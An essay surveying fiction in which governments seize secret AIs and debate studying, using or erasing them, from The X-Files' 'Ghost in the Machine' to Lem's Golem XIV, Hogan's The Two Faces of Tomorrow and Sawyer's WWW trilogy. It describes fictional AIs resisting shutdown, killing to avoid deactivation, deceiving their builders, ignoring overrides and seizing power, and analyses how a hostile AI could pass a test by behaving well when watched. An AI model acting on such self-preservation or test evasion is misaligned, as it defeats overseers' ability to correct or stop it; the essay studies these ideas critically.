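# Fiction in which a government seizes a secret AI and must decide whether to study it, use it or shut it down

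## The plot and its history

In some novels, films and television episodes, a government discovers an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that someone has built or grown in secret, seizes it or tries to, and must decide what to do with it. Some officials want to study the machine, some want to destroy it, and others want to use it before another country builds its own. Occasionally a character objects that the machine has rights. The plot dates back to at least the early 1960s, and writers were still using it in the 2020s.

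The plot has four steps: discovery, seizure, argument and outcome. First, someone in government learns that the AI exists, often because it has done something that has no other explanation. The state then takes control of the machine, its hardware, its code or its maker. The argument is over what to do next, and it distinguishes these works from the much larger number of stories about machines that rebel. The outcome includes both what the officials decide and what happens afterward, which may be quite different.

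A "secret AI" can be either an advanced AI that the story's government did not know existed or one that a state hides from its public or its rivals. A story can contain both, since one branch of a government may know about an AI that another does not.

### A complete example: "Ghost in the Machine"

The American network Fox broadcast "Ghost in the Machine", the seventh episode of *The X-Files*, on 29 October 1993. Howard Gordon, who wrote it with Alex Gansa, ranked it as the worst episode of the first season, and Doux Reviews' *The X-Files* (2009) describes its talking computer as more comical than scary. TV Obsessive's *The X-Files’ “Ghost in the Machine” Is a Solid ’90s Cyber Thriller* (2026) is much more favorable. The episode is a convenient example because it goes through all four steps in forty-five minutes.

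The story takes place at the headquarters of Eurisko, a software company in Crystal City, Virginia. A computer called the Central Operating System, or COS, runs the building's doors, lifts, lighting, cameras and telephones. Brad Wilczek, who founded the company and designed COS, quits after a quarrel with the chief executive, Benjamin Drake. That night Drake writes a memo proposing to shut COS down as unprofitable. COS reads the memo through a security camera as he writes, lures him into a bathroom and locks the door. When he tries the manual override key, COS electrocutes him.

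Two FBI agents, Fox Mulder and Dana Scully, join the investigation at the request of Mulder's former partner, Jerry Lamana. At first they look for a human murderer, and the evidence points to Wilczek, one of the few people who could have turned the building into a weapon. Wilczek tries to reach COS from his home computer and cannot get in. He drives to the office, finds that the system has learned to talk, and then watches on its screens as it crashes the lift carrying Lamana. Wilczek confesses to the killing.

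The Defense Department then occupies Wilczek's house and sends Mulder away. Deep Throat, Mulder's informant inside the government, tells him that COS is an artificial intelligence and that the Pentagon wants it. The FBI has found the machine by chance while investigating a murder, but the Defense Department has known enough for some time to place an agent, Claude Peterson, under cover as the building's systems engineer.

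In a prison cell, Wilczek admits to Mulder that he confessed falsely to keep the technology out of the government's hands. He compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Mulder says that Oppenheimer may have had regrets but never denied responsibility. As Doux Reviews transcribes the dialogue, Wilczek replies, "His mistake was in sharing it with an immoral government." He then agrees to write a computer virus that will destroy COS.

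Wilczek's position is odd because he fears the state more than he fears his machine. He confesses even though this leaves a system that has killed two people in charge of an office building, and he accepts its destruction only when the military would otherwise own it. TV Obsessive points to a similar inconsistency in his career, because he avoids men who value his work for its destructive power but allies himself with investors who cannot understand it. Mulder argues more simply that COS should be destroyed because it has killed people.

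Peterson lets Mulder into the computer room, then drops his cover and tries to stop him from loading the virus, because his department wants the machine intact. Scully arrives and holds Peterson at gunpoint while Mulder finishes loading the virus. As it takes hold, the machine pleads with its maker by name, but no one in the room responds to the plea. *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and the (post-)human in The X-Files* (Goody and Mackay, 2023) connects the machine's words with the dying speech of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Mulder has already described self-preservation as the primary instinct of all sentient beings and applied this description to COS, so he grants that the machine is sentient, but he draws no moral conclusion from that.

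Afterwards, Deep Throat tells Mulder that the government is holding Wilczek at an undisclosed location and that "they can do anything they want". He also says that the virus left no trace of the program and that Defense Department scientists have examined the machine without success. In the last scene, Peterson and a team at Eurisko are still trying to recover COS from the remains. His superiors tell him to destroy the hardware within six hours, apparently more out of disappointment with the research than fear of the machine. Peterson swears that he will figure it out even if it kills him, and behind him COS turns back on and watches.

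### The terms

A few terms recur in discussions of this plot, and the episode illustrates most of them.

Containment means keeping an AI running while limiting what it can reach and affect. Nobody at Eurisko tries to contain COS. It uses its modem to copy files from Scully's home computer over the telephone line.

Erasure means destroying the AI and every copy of it. Characters who have only switched the machine off for a time tend to believe that they have erased it. Deep Throat vouches that the AI has been erased, but the closing shot suggests that Mulder only interrupted it.

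Control of an AI is lost when the people responsible can no longer correct or stop it, so when that happens depends on who those people are. Wilczek loses control of COS, his own system, when it rejects his login, but Mulder can still stop it after Lamana's death with the right program and access to the right room.

Racing means developing or using an AI quickly because one expects a rival to do so otherwise. There is no racing in "Ghost in the Machine", because the Pentagon wants COS but no foreign power is after it. This makes the dispute over whether to study or destroy COS unusually simple, since neither side can base its argument on what an enemy would do during a delay.

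A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. COS is not one. It is cunning within the building it controls, but two determined people with a virus defeat it in an evening. This matters when judging whether to seize an AI, because a plan that works against COS may be useless against a superintelligence that can foresee it.

### Which works fit

The fullest match besides "Ghost in the Machine" is Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977). In it, a naval investigator traces a student's escaped program, and the military uses the program as a guard but later reverses that decision.

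Several better-known works fit only in part. They involve secrecy and a dangerous machine, but the state owns the machine from the start. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's 1970 film of it, the American government builds the computer, gives it control of the nuclear arsenal and never gets that control back. The government does discover a secret machine, but it is a Soviet counterpart named Guardian. In Martin Caidin's novel *The God Machine* (1968), a technician on a secret American project sets out to destroy it. In the film *WarGames* (1983), an Air Force computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

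The BBC serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, only partly fits this plot. The British government builds the computer itself, from a design received by radio from another galaxy. The military then takes the project from the scientists, so the seizure happens within the state.

In other works the state never gains control of the AI. In Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Watch* (2010), an AI emerges from the World Wide Web, which nobody designed to think, so officials have no maker to arrest and no single building to occupy. The argument over what to do with the AI still works very well in this version, and arguably works better, because the officials must decide under greater uncertainty.

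*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario, a story about a possible future that is also meant as a forecast or warning. In it, the American government knows from early on about the company that builds the AI and gradually draws closer to it. The company and the government together keep the AI secret from the public and from China.

| Work | Year, country | Who made the AI | Who finds it | Options argued | What people decide | How it ends |
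|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A for Andromeda* (television serial) | 1961, UK | The British government, from instructions in a radio signal | John Fleming, a scientist, who recognises the signal as a program | Use it for defence and industry; destroy it | The government keeps using it | Fleming takes an axe to the computer, and the plans burn |
| *Colossus* (novel and film) | 1966, UK; 1970, US | The American government; the Soviet government makes its twin | Colossus detects the Soviet machine | Link the two machines; separate them; disarm their missiles covertly | Both governments cut the link, then restore it after missile launches | The joined machines rule the world |
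| *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel) | 1977, US | Gregory Burgess, a student | A naval investigator tracing a break-in | Employ it as a guard; destroy it | The military employs it, then attacks it | An explosion destroys the site; months later a terminal answers |
| "Ghost in the Machine" (television episode) | 1993, US | Brad Wilczek, a company founder | The FBI, through a murder; the Defense Department, through an undercover agent | Acquire and study it; destroy it | Mulder loads a virus; the department studies the remains, then orders their destruction | COS comes back to life |
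| *Watch* (novel) | 2010, Canada | Nobody; it emerges from the Web | A teenager who befriends it, then a secret American agency | Let it live; purge it | Officials set out to purge it | It survives into a sequel, *Wonder* (2011) |
| *AI 2027* (scenario) | 2025, US | OpenBrain, a fictional company | Company researchers, who find that the model has goals of its own | Continue, because China is close behind; stop and build a safer model | A committee of company and government members continues in one version and slows down in the other | The AI kills nearly everyone, or a small group of people keeps control |

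The table is a selection, so it can't show how common any outcome is in fiction generally. Most of the AIs in it survive the attempt to stop them, but this may reflect the needs of a plot more than how hard a real AI would be to stop. If officials switched the AI off in the first chapter, there would be little story left to tell, and such a book would probably not have been considered for the table.

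### From the weapons laboratory to the network

The case for suppressing machines before they grow dangerous is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of a remote country ban machinery after reading a treatise on its evolution. It would be "safer to nip the mischief in the bud", according to the treatise. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The novel does not have the plot described in this report, because the Erewhonians act on a forecast and have no captured machine to argue over.

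The rest of the plot seems to have come from nuclear weapons research, which offered a model of how a modern state keeps a dangerous invention, with a remote site, cleared scientists, a military customer and a maker who has second thoughts about work that is no longer his. Hoyle and Elliot put their computer in a military establishment in Scotland and had it design missiles. Jones put Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains and gave it control of the arsenal. Thirty years later, Wilczek still cited Oppenheimer to explain himself.

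The analogy is weak in one respect, because an atomic bomb stays in its locked store even if the dispute about it takes years. The writers kept the secrecy and the locked store, but the AI they put there can act on its own while officials are still talking.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the AI in these works was usually one large computer in one place. Goody and Mackay find such computers throughout the science fiction of the period: Isaac Asimov's Multivac, a government-run computer in stories from 1955 onwards; several machines in the work of Philip K. Dick; and AM, the genocidal Cold War computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). They think Ellison's story shows how the close ties between computing and the military influenced what writers imagined. Those ties also brought generals and ministers into the plot, since a story about a military computer involves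 the people who control it.

A single computer also gives the officials a clear physical task. They can control the machine by holding the building, and anyone who gets inside can destroy it with an axe, as Fleming does. But the copies of the original message are in a safe, and as long as they exist someone can build the computer again.

From the late 1970s, stories with this plot began to feature AIs that live in networks. Arthur C. Clarke had already imagined one in "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), in which the world's telephone system becomes conscious and its satellites stop obeying commands from the ground, but his characters have no time to debate what to do. Ryan's P-1 spreads from computer to computer over telecommunications links and deals with the authorities at length. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing Police restrict the autonomy of AIs, so containment is a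 routine part of law enforcement rather than an emergency.

After this change, seizing the computer no longer guaranteed control of the AI. Soldiers can still storm a computer room, but they may destroy only one copy of many, and officials cannot be sure afterwards what the raid achieved.

The two kinds of machine overlap for a long time. COS belongs to the older type, with a body, a control room and a red-lit camera for an eye, although it appeared on television nine years after *Neuromancer*. The newer type did not appear in *The X-Files* until 1998, in "Kill Switch", which Gibson wrote with Tom Maddox and in which a programmer has let an AI loose on the internet to evolve. Goody and Mackay add that "Ghost in the Machine" aired at the end of an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest in the field that had lasted through the 1980s and into the early 1990s. The fictional Pentagon's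 desire for COS therefore probably owes more to earlier films and the Cold War than to anything AI researchers were building at the time.

However, the episode anticipates a later change in who makes the AI. Goody and Mackay read Wilczek as part of a standard story about American computing, in which an invention starts in the counterculture (he followed the Grateful Dead and founded Eurisko in his parents' garage), passes to big business and ends with the military. In *AI 2027* the maker is a large company with government contacts, so a state that wants its AI has to deal with an institution instead of arresting one man.

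What is kept secret depends on who made the AI. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, everybody knows that OpenBrain exists and sells AI, so the company can hide only how capable its newest model is and whether the model still does what its developers intend. A government would also have to seize or erase something different, the model's weights, which are a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Chinese spies steal the weights of one OpenBrain model months before the American committee must decide what to do about a more advanced successor.

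## The case for keeping it and studying it

Officials who have just seized a secret AI usually know one or two things it has done but almost nothing about why. Those who want to keep it start by arguing that they need to find out why. An AI that has killed someone may be hostile, or it may have followed a badly worded instruction, and these call for different responses. Nobody can tell which without examining it.

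Those who want to study the machine add that erasure is final, whereas a government that studies it can still destroy it later. Erasing one AI also doesn't prevent another from appearing in a different laboratory, and if one does, officials will know no more about it than they knew about the first.

Keeping the machine to study it is worthwhile if the value of what the officials would learn is greater than the added chance of losing control of it during the study, multiplied by the harm that would follow. In these stories the scientists tend to dwell on the value of the knowledge and the frightened officials on the harm, while hardly anyone has a good estimate of the added chance of losing control. The knowledge is also worth very little if the officials would be unwilling to destroy the machine after a bad result.

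The claim that the knowledge is irreplaceable is in some tension with the claim that another machine is coming, because a second machine would give people another chance to learn. Both can be true if such machines arise from a process that is common but poorly understood. Another would then probably appear somewhere, but nobody could make one on purpose in a safe place.

### An accident that nobody can repeat

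Astro Teller's novel *Exegesis* (1997) comes close to this situation. Teller was a doctoral student in AI and a grandson of Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. In Publishers Weekly's summary, a graduate student named Alice Lu has spent three years on EDGAR (Eager Discovery Gather And Retrieval), a program that collects information from the web. After a few minor modifications, it becomes Edgar, which is intensely curious, protects itself and seems self-aware.

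Edgar is an emergent AI, meaning it arises from a system nobody designed to think, and the reviewer Chris Mitchell calls Alice its accidental creator. The A.V. Club's *Astro Teller* praises the novel for not getting bogged down in how she did it. For a government, however, how she did it would be the most important question. If Alice cannot say which change mattered, her notes are a poor substitute for the program, and erasing Edgar would destroy the best evidence of how an AI can emerge by accident.

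In *Exegesis*, Alice cannot stop Edgar from pursuing new knowledge across the internet, according to the summary on TV Tropes, and the publisher's description on PaperBackSwap mentions that the government wants to capture Edgar. Questioning a program like Edgar, which exists to gather information, has an unusual drawback, because an interrogator who asks whether it has read a certain file reveals that the file exists.

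The form of the novel suggests a gentler kind of study. Alice and Edgar communicate only by e-mail, and Mitchell thinks this creates an intimacy usually missing from fiction about AI, where machines tend to be either murderous or servile. Alice can learn a good deal about Edgar by writing to it, which is what advocates of study want. But she can't independently check its answers, and she could do little if she came to think it was dangerous.

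### Golem XIV and its two introductions

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, whose first part appeared in Polish in 1973, shows what might happen if a government kept such a machine and let scientists talk to it for years. Most of the work consists of the computer's lectures. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the collection that contains it, Lem gives the computer's history in a foreword attributed to Irving Creve, a fictional scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

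The American military wants a computer that is a better strategist than any the Soviet Union could build. Engineers cannot design one directly, so they breed it, letting generations of programs develop on a federal network at night, when few people use it. They build obedience to the President and devotion to the national interest into the machines the way evolution builds urges into animals. A professor named Eldon Patch warns that a sufficiently intelligent computer may come to question every principle its makers gave it, and may find a way around any it cannot oppose openly. The board in charge of the project dismisses him. Its prototypes keep passing their tests. The government orders one prototype specially to investigate machine morality, and every attempt to subvert it fails.

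The later machines are less cooperative. Golem XII estimates a general's intelligence and then refuses to work with him, and the project dismantles it. Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's military doctrine or America's position in the world, and it does not change its mind when threatened with dismantling. A rival model, Honest Annie, stops answering anyone after nine months of education. By Creve's account, the United States has spent $276 billion to build "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines run on light).

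Someone in the Pentagon orders soldiers to dismantle Golem XIV and Honest Annie, but the armed guards refuse to let them. Congress investigates for two years. A group of congressmen close to the President then saves both machines, and the Pentagon agrees to lend them to MIT permanently.

Creve believes this was the right outcome. His case for keeping Golem doesn't rest on any military or practical benefit. He says that Golem has no interest in power, so humanity is in no danger of machines of its kind taking over. The only trait it shares with people is curiosity. He admits that the researchers are no closer to understanding Golem than when it came into existence, and that he has grown attached to it although he knows how little it values this.

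A second introduction, in the voice of a general, gives the Pentagon's side. The general says that the builders knew what they were doing. In his account, a lesser mind cannot assemble a greater one piece by piece, so they had to make an embryo that would develop itself past a certain threshold, much as a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself above a critical mass. He faults Golem for changing from a machine under its builders' control into its own builder without telling anybody. When a congressional committee raised the matter, Golem replied that Daedalus had not told King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax either. By then it could thwart any control its builders applied.

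The general also reports Creve's answer that wanting to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than Golem's deception. He knows of no ethical arithmetic that could settle the point, but he insists that the builders would have been irresponsible madmen not to try to keep control.

He doesn't ask for Golem's destruction. He claims that no senior official ever officially demanded it, and attributes the attempts to people expressing private opinions. He objects that MIT is publishing a book of Golem's lectures that leaves out how Golem escaped control. Bereś (2015) notes in *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts") that the later Polish version of Lem's work does not reprint the introduction.

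Creve may well be right about the morality, but he does not answer the general's factual point. Golem deceived its makers, even if it had a good reason, and the scientists at MIT depend on it for most of what they know. Golem influences who attends the sessions and admits some guests only if they keep silent. It changes the subject or ends a session without explanation. It can predict what a visitor will say by modeling his mind. It has rebuilt itself several times, so the engineers no longer fully know its structure. MIT hardly contains it, since Golem is still connected to the federal network and can look up a prospective guest within seconds.

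The work also changes the scientists. In the afterword, a colleague of Creve's recalls that the two of them secretly considered themselves the elect, and he doubts that anyone in their place could have resisted. Scientists who saw themselves this way would have found it hard to recommend shutting the AI down.

The machines ended the study themselves. One night, a few hours after a lecture that the narrator later understood as a farewell, Golem and Honest Annie fell silent. Most of the experts who examined the hardware concluded that the machines had damaged it deliberately so that nobody could repair or revive them. The argument that erasure destroys knowledge assumes that the government decides when the knowledge is lost, which isn't the case in Lem's story.

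The afterword also casts doubt on Creve's reassurance about danger, which came from Golem, the machine that would talk to him. Conspirators had tried repeatedly to blow up both machines with a truck full of dynamite. First the truck's brakes jammed, then a radio transmitter failed. Two organizers came down with meningitis, a backup team was burned in a fire, and four people died when the dynamite exploded during loading. The narrator cannot prove it, but he believes that Honest Annie caused all of this, with about as much malice as a person swatting flies. Although the researchers had both machines in their care, they learned the outline of Annie's powers only because Golem chose to reveal it in its last lecture.

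Lem raises a further doubt about V. Most of what Golem says is unfit for general publication because only specialists, or nobody at all, could understand it. The narrator explains that people can't use knowledge too far ahead of what they already know. Alchemists, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb even if they had learned quantum mechanics. If he is right, a superintelligence could answer every question honestly without helping the officials decide what to do with it.

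### A test in orbit

In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), the characters study an AI through an experiment rather than conversation. The government runs the AI, so it isn't secret from them and the novel only partly fits the plot. But the novel has the most careful plan for studying a dangerous machine of any of these works.

A computer network called TITAN manages much of the world, and engineers have begun to add self-teaching software called HESPER. According to Daily Kos, the story starts when a survey crew on the Moon asks TITAN what resources are available for reshaping some terrain, and the system devises its own solution and carries it out, with nearly fatal results. Officials consider removing HESPER, replacing it with something better or giving up on further AI. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who advises them, remembers a space station built for biological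 research that was too dangerous to do on Earth, and proposes the same for AI. The government converts a nearly finished orbital city, Janus, and puts a computer called Spartacus in charge of it.

In the Baen edition, the risk of letting TITAN grow is acceptable if nothing Spartacus does can prevent people from switching it off, but not if Spartacus manages to create an "unpullable plug". Switching Spartacus off once would prove nothing, because a machine that has never been threatened has no reason to have defenses. The team therefore plans to switch key parts off and on repeatedly and see what the machine learns to do about it. TITAN could learn the same lesson from power cuts and similar accidents on Earth.

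For this to work, Spartacus has to care about being interrupted, and a group led by a programmer named Kim gives it that motive. In the chapter on their work, also in the Baen edition, the group gives a trial system two sets of tasks and ranks one above the other, but attaches an instinct to the lower-ranked set. Within twenty hours, the system reverses the ranking. It also ignores override commands, and the group can stop it only by turning off the computer.

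Spartacus will also control repair drones. Frank Wescott, who thinks the project is a waste of money, is challenged in a demonstration to stop a small automated machine from making parts. He unplugs cables, throws one in the trash, removes the main motor and takes an axe to the wiring, and each time the drones repair the damage. He finally wins by disabling the computer that directs them. In a network as large as TITAN, another computer would have taken over.

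Melvin Krantz, one of the planners, then explains the test to the officers who will live on Janus. The Baen text sets out these steps:

1. The team cuts power to one or more of the main processors that coordinate the system. They expect Spartacus to reroute power around the break, and probably to outsmart them.
2. They break the power line at a hand-operated substation that no rerouting can avoid. If Spartacus sends drones to build a bypass, it has traced the problem to a particular place in the physical world.
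3. They tear the bypass out whenever it appears. If Spartacus merely keeps rebuilding it, the test ends and the humans have won, because a few thousand people can dismantle a system faster than drones can repair it.
4. If Spartacus begins to keep people and their drones away from the substations, they force their way in with special destroyer drones or other weapons.
5. If the fight gets out of hand, they cut off Spartacus's entire power supply with manual switches. A separate fusion plant keeps life support running.
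6. If even that fails, they have lost. Spaceships fire missiles at the solar receivers that power Spartacus, and do so automatically if they lose contact with the station. The last resort is evacuation.

The line between winning and losing falls after the fifth step because engineers could plausibly build on Earth the safeguards imitated up to that point, but not the missiles. The humans have agreed in advance that if they lose, they will conclude that adequate safeguards for the whole planet are impracticable. This is much better than MIT's arrangement with Golem, in which nobody has said what result would count against the machine.

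Two members of the team object. Wescott says no computer can stop a person from throwing a manual switch. Kim, who has watched her own program evolve, asks why anyone would deliberately create an enemy and then arm it. She also worries that people may be building their own successors when they could choose not to. Dyer replies that the team will not know for sure unless it tries to find out.

Casualties mount as the humans provoke Spartacus and it tries to work out what is happening to it, and the humans find that they can't switch it off. The book ends happily, though Daily Kos notes that it does so against nearly impossible odds, and a Goodreads reader says that humans have to learn to coexist with the machine. Hogan thus shows that Wescott is wrong, but he does not really answer Kim. The team learns what it wanted to know, but people die in the process, and everyone on the station might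 easily have been killed.

Hogan decided who would win, so the result is not evidence about real machines. The design of the test can still be judged, and the main difficulty is applying the result to Earth. The programmers gave Spartacus an urge to protect itself, which TITAN might never develop. A hostile Spartacus would therefore show what a system with that urge and a supply of drones can do, but not how likely TITAN is to become such a system. A human victory would be just as hard to interpret, because the inhabitants of Janus are mostly trained military personnel who have spent months preparing for this particular opponent, and few cities would be so well prepared. Krantz himself claims only that a victory would justify confidence for "quite a few years".

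### When the machine knows it is being tested

Lem's board and Hogan's planners would both count good behavior in the machine's favor, even though a machine that knows it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Its good behavior would then be weak evidence of how it would act when it isn't being tested.

Officials learn little when a captured AI passes a test that a hostile AI would recognize. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the AI is hostile, and that a friendly AI always passes. If a hostile AI that suspects nothing passes only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that this one is hostile to about 2%. If a hostile AI recognizes the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 19%.

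Hogan's planners avoid part of this problem by starting with an ignorant machine. Spartacus does not know that anyone is testing it or, at first, that people exist. Dyer also tells his colleagues that Janus will contain safety overrides hidden from the system. However, the test gradually removes this ignorance. By the fourth step, Spartacus must have inferred that something is reaching the substations and interfering with it. A machine that can infer this might go a little further and work out that the interference is an experiment.

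Under the rules, Spartacus loses if it only repairs the damage, and the humans then go ahead and expand TITAN. A cunning machine that wanted to be let loose on Earth could therefore pass the test by making repairs and waiting, since the plan is able to detect a machine only if it fights. None of the officers at Krantz's briefing raises this possibility, though they ask about many other failures.

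A test can also mislead if the machine changes afterwards, as Golem may have done. The prototypes that satisfied the board may not have been pretending. The general describes Golem as changing gradually as it worked, and if that is right, earlier tests could have been accurate when the board ran them and wrong a few years later. Hiding the purpose of a test does not solve this problem. The board would have had to keep testing and recognize when the machine had changed.

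A supporter of study could reply that researchers should look inside the machine instead of relying on how it behaves. These stories give little reason to expect that to work. Golem has rebuilt itself beyond its engineers' understanding, and in "Ghost in the Machine" the Pentagon's scientists find nothing in COS before it comes back on. A better reply is that bad behavior remains informative even when good behavior does not. Golem refused to serve even though officials were threatening to dismantle it. A machine that only wanted to survive would probably have pretended to obey, so the scientists had some reason to believe what Golem told them on that one point.

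### When study becomes hoarding

Even a safe machine can be a problem if the people who study it have no reason to stop. Daniel Suarez's novel *Influx* (2014) gives an extreme example, in which a secret American agency, the Bureau of Technology Control, has been seizing inventions and abducting their inventors for half a century. According to a Shelf Awareness review (2014), the bureau believes it is preventing the chaos that such discoveries would cause.

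The bureau's official reason is a version of the argument for study. It is supposed to assess each invention's social, political, environmental and economic effects in order to preserve social order. Yet according to Kirkus Reviews' *Influx*, it uses the inventions it has quarantined, including AI, and Shelf Awareness adds that this has put it decades ahead of everyone else. The bureau keeps the technology to itself for as long as it decides that the world is not ready, so it would need unusual honesty ever to finish its assessment.

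The bureau's use of AI shows how far it has drifted from its purpose. It locked the technology away as dangerous, but according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Influx*, AIs now maintain the security around its covert activities. Bookreporter adds that the bureau is trying to create consciousness without free will, so it also has plans for what kind of AI should exist.

The bureau does not even learn much. According to a reader's review on Worlds Without End, it develops a captured gravity-control device to an advanced level in about three years. The bureau can then fling its victims into the sky, as the New York Journal of Books describes. But it never learns how the device works, so it needs to force the inventor, Jon Grady, to help.

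Suarez does not believe that such an agency exists. He told Publishers Weekly that the bureau was his reaction to growing secrecy and the imbalance of power it creates. In the novel, Grady exposes the bureau by escaping from its prison and telling federal agents what it has been doing, with help from a defector named Alexa. But exposure alone would not settle who should examine a dangerous invention. The American government in the novel already knows about the bureau, but cannot control it and keeps quiet to avoid a panic.

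Hogan's and Lem's stories include some of the protections that Suarez's bureau lacks. Dyer's team commits in advance to what each result will mean, and it takes along a reporter, Laura Fenning, as an outside observer who can tell the public what happened. MIT admits visitors from other countries and publishes some of Golem's lectures. Even so, the narrator of Lem's afterword notices that money for improving Golem's building comes very easily, and he suspects that the Pentagon has never stopped hoping to get some use out of the machines it lent.

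## The case for erasing it at once

A government that keeps a secret AI to study it assumes that it can still destroy the AI later. Officials who want to erase the AI at once think it will soon be too clever or too widespread to destroy, so they have to act before they know whether it is dangerous. For them, it is enough that nobody can rule out that the AI is hostile and that they may not get another chance to destroy it.

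In Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy (*Wake*, 2009; *Watch*, 2010; *Wonder*, 2011), an Air Force colonel makes this argument at length to people with the power to act on it. Sawyer is plainly on the AI's side, but parts of the colonel's case are hard to answer.

### From chatbot to target

Sawyer's AI, Webmind, has no maker. Logos con carne's *Sawyer* explains that faulty software has left billions of lost data packets circulating on the internet, each flipping between two states as it travels. Together they behave like a huge grid of switches, which eventually begins to think. When *Watch* opens, the only person who has talked to Webmind is Caitlin Decter, a fifteen-year-old in Waterloo, Ontario. Caitlin was born blind, but an implant gave her sight in one eye, and Webmind sees the world by intercepting the implant's signals.

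In Sawyer's *Watch* (2010), Shelton Halleck, an analyst in a secret unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), notices that someone is copying Caitlin's signals on their way to a laboratory in Tokyo and sending data back to her, but he cannot trace the other party. He and his supervisor, Tony Moretti, suspect espionage because Caitlin's father, Malcolm, is a physicist who works with a former member of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Another analyst then reads Caitlin's instant messages and finds some odd questions, which Malcolm typed to find out whether his daughter's new friend was human. The analysts recognize them as a version of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.

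Moretti sends for an expert, Colonel Peyton Hume, who has a doctorate from MIT and twenty years in the Air Force. Hume reads the transcripts and sees no AI in them. Whatever Malcolm was talking to failed his tests, so Hume calls it an intriguing chatbot. He says a machine cannot be conscious, because computers only add and subtract.

Halleck then asks what follows if the AI isn't a program. He can't trace it to any computer, and he thinks it arose from the structure of the web. Hume rereads the transcripts and changes his mind. He says that if nobody programmed it, nobody knows how it works, and they have to shut it down.

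Webmind does nothing new during this conversation. Hume changes his mind only because he no longer believes that somebody understands it. People who want to study a captured AI don't understand it either, but they see that as a reason to keep it. Any rule that applies only to emergent AIs also depends on someone recognizing one, and Hume's reversal suggests how that could fail. If Halleck had kept quiet, the government's own expert would have told Moretti there was nothing to worry about.

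### The Pandora protocol

Hume tells Moretti that a policy for this situation already exists, called the Pandora protocol. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studied the problem in 2001, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, adopted the result as a working policy in 2003. According to its last page, an emergent AI will probably grow more sophisticated from moment to moment and may soon escape any attempt to contain it. If officials can't isolate it completely and immediately, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option".

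Under the protocol, therefore, very strict containment comes first and erasure is the fallback. This order makes sense for an AI in a building, where Hume says he would cut both the communications lines and the power. But someone who can cut the lines can usually cut the power too. With Webmind, the analysts can do neither, because they don't know where it is and the web has no single off switch. The protocol seems not to allow for the possibility that whatever makes an AI impossible to isolate may also make it impossible to kill. When Moretti asks how to kill it, Hume calls this a good question. Moretti says they need a target, and Halleck has none.

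Deciding such things in advance has some merit. Hogan's scientists in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* do so too, which makes it harder for them to explain away a bad result. But everyone on Hogan's station knows the rules, whereas Moretti has never heard of Pandora and doubts that the President has read it. When he says that the choice isn't his, Hume answers that "the decision has already been made". In practice, a small group of specialists made it years earlier, and the people who would have to carry it out are learning of it on a Saturday morning a month before an election.

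Moretti's staff reach the Secretary of State, who is in Milan meeting allies. She asks Hume whether anyone on the DARPA team disagreed. He concedes there were several views but says nobody who argued for an alternative could guarantee security, so the group agreed to take the safer course.

Her question is good, but Hume answers it poorly. He rejects the alternatives because they offer no guarantee, but he has just admitted to Moretti that erasure offers none either. He has also told Moretti that a separate study by the research organization RAND came to the same conclusion, but Hume's own side commissioned that study, which makes it less reassuring. The Secretary never learns what the dissenters proposed.

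Another difficulty she raises is that the Chinese government recently killed 10,000 peasants in Shanxi province to stop an outbreak of bird flu, and some of the allies want the President to take action against China. Hume says the Chinese did the right thing, because the infection passed easily between people and could have threatened all of humanity. They didn't hesitate, and he thinks the United States shouldn't either.

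The two cases are less alike than he suggests. Chinese officials had a spreading disease in front of them, whereas Webmind has so far chatted with a teenager and her family. If only expected deaths count, Hume's reasoning would also permit killing 10,000 people to avoid any risk greater than one in 700,000 that all seven billion people on Earth will die. Hardly anyone could estimate a risk that small, so an official who reasons this way could justify almost any atrocity by naming a large enough disaster.

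The Secretary doesn't press him on this. She worries that the public would condemn the government if it found out, and Hume replies that without the protocol there may be nobody left free to condemn anything. She tells both men not to act rashly and says the President will want to weigh his options.

Before Hume can finish objecting, Halleck bursts in to report that the AI has hung. Webmind, which the officials have spent the morning discussing how to kill, has nearly destroyed itself by accident. It tried to read more than a dozen websites at once, and its thoughts turned into nonsense.

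### How the trilogy ends

Webmind recovers. Later in *Watch*, it announces itself to the world and abolishes spam e-mail as a gift, according to Logos con carne. It also survives a determined attempt to shut it down, and Shelf Reflections' *WWW* (2011) notes that this teaches it a lot about how people might try to destroy it.

In Sawyer's *Wonder* (2011), Hume turns to the hacker underground for help with another attempt. Hackers then begin to disappear, and Webmind is an obvious suspect. Accounts differ on who authorized the campaign. Penguin Random House's *The WWW Trilogy Series* says the Pentagon recruits the hackers, while *WWW*, from Alternative Worlds, says the President approves any force Hume needs. OverDrive's catalogue description says China also plans to eliminate Webmind.

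Nobody succeeds in erasing Webmind. In the climax, according to Shelf Reflections, it takes over China with the help of a group of hackers and deposes the government, which gives up without a fight. The epilogue is set billions of years later, when the Sun is about to expand. By then humanity has spread to the stars, and Webmind is the last consciousness on Earth.

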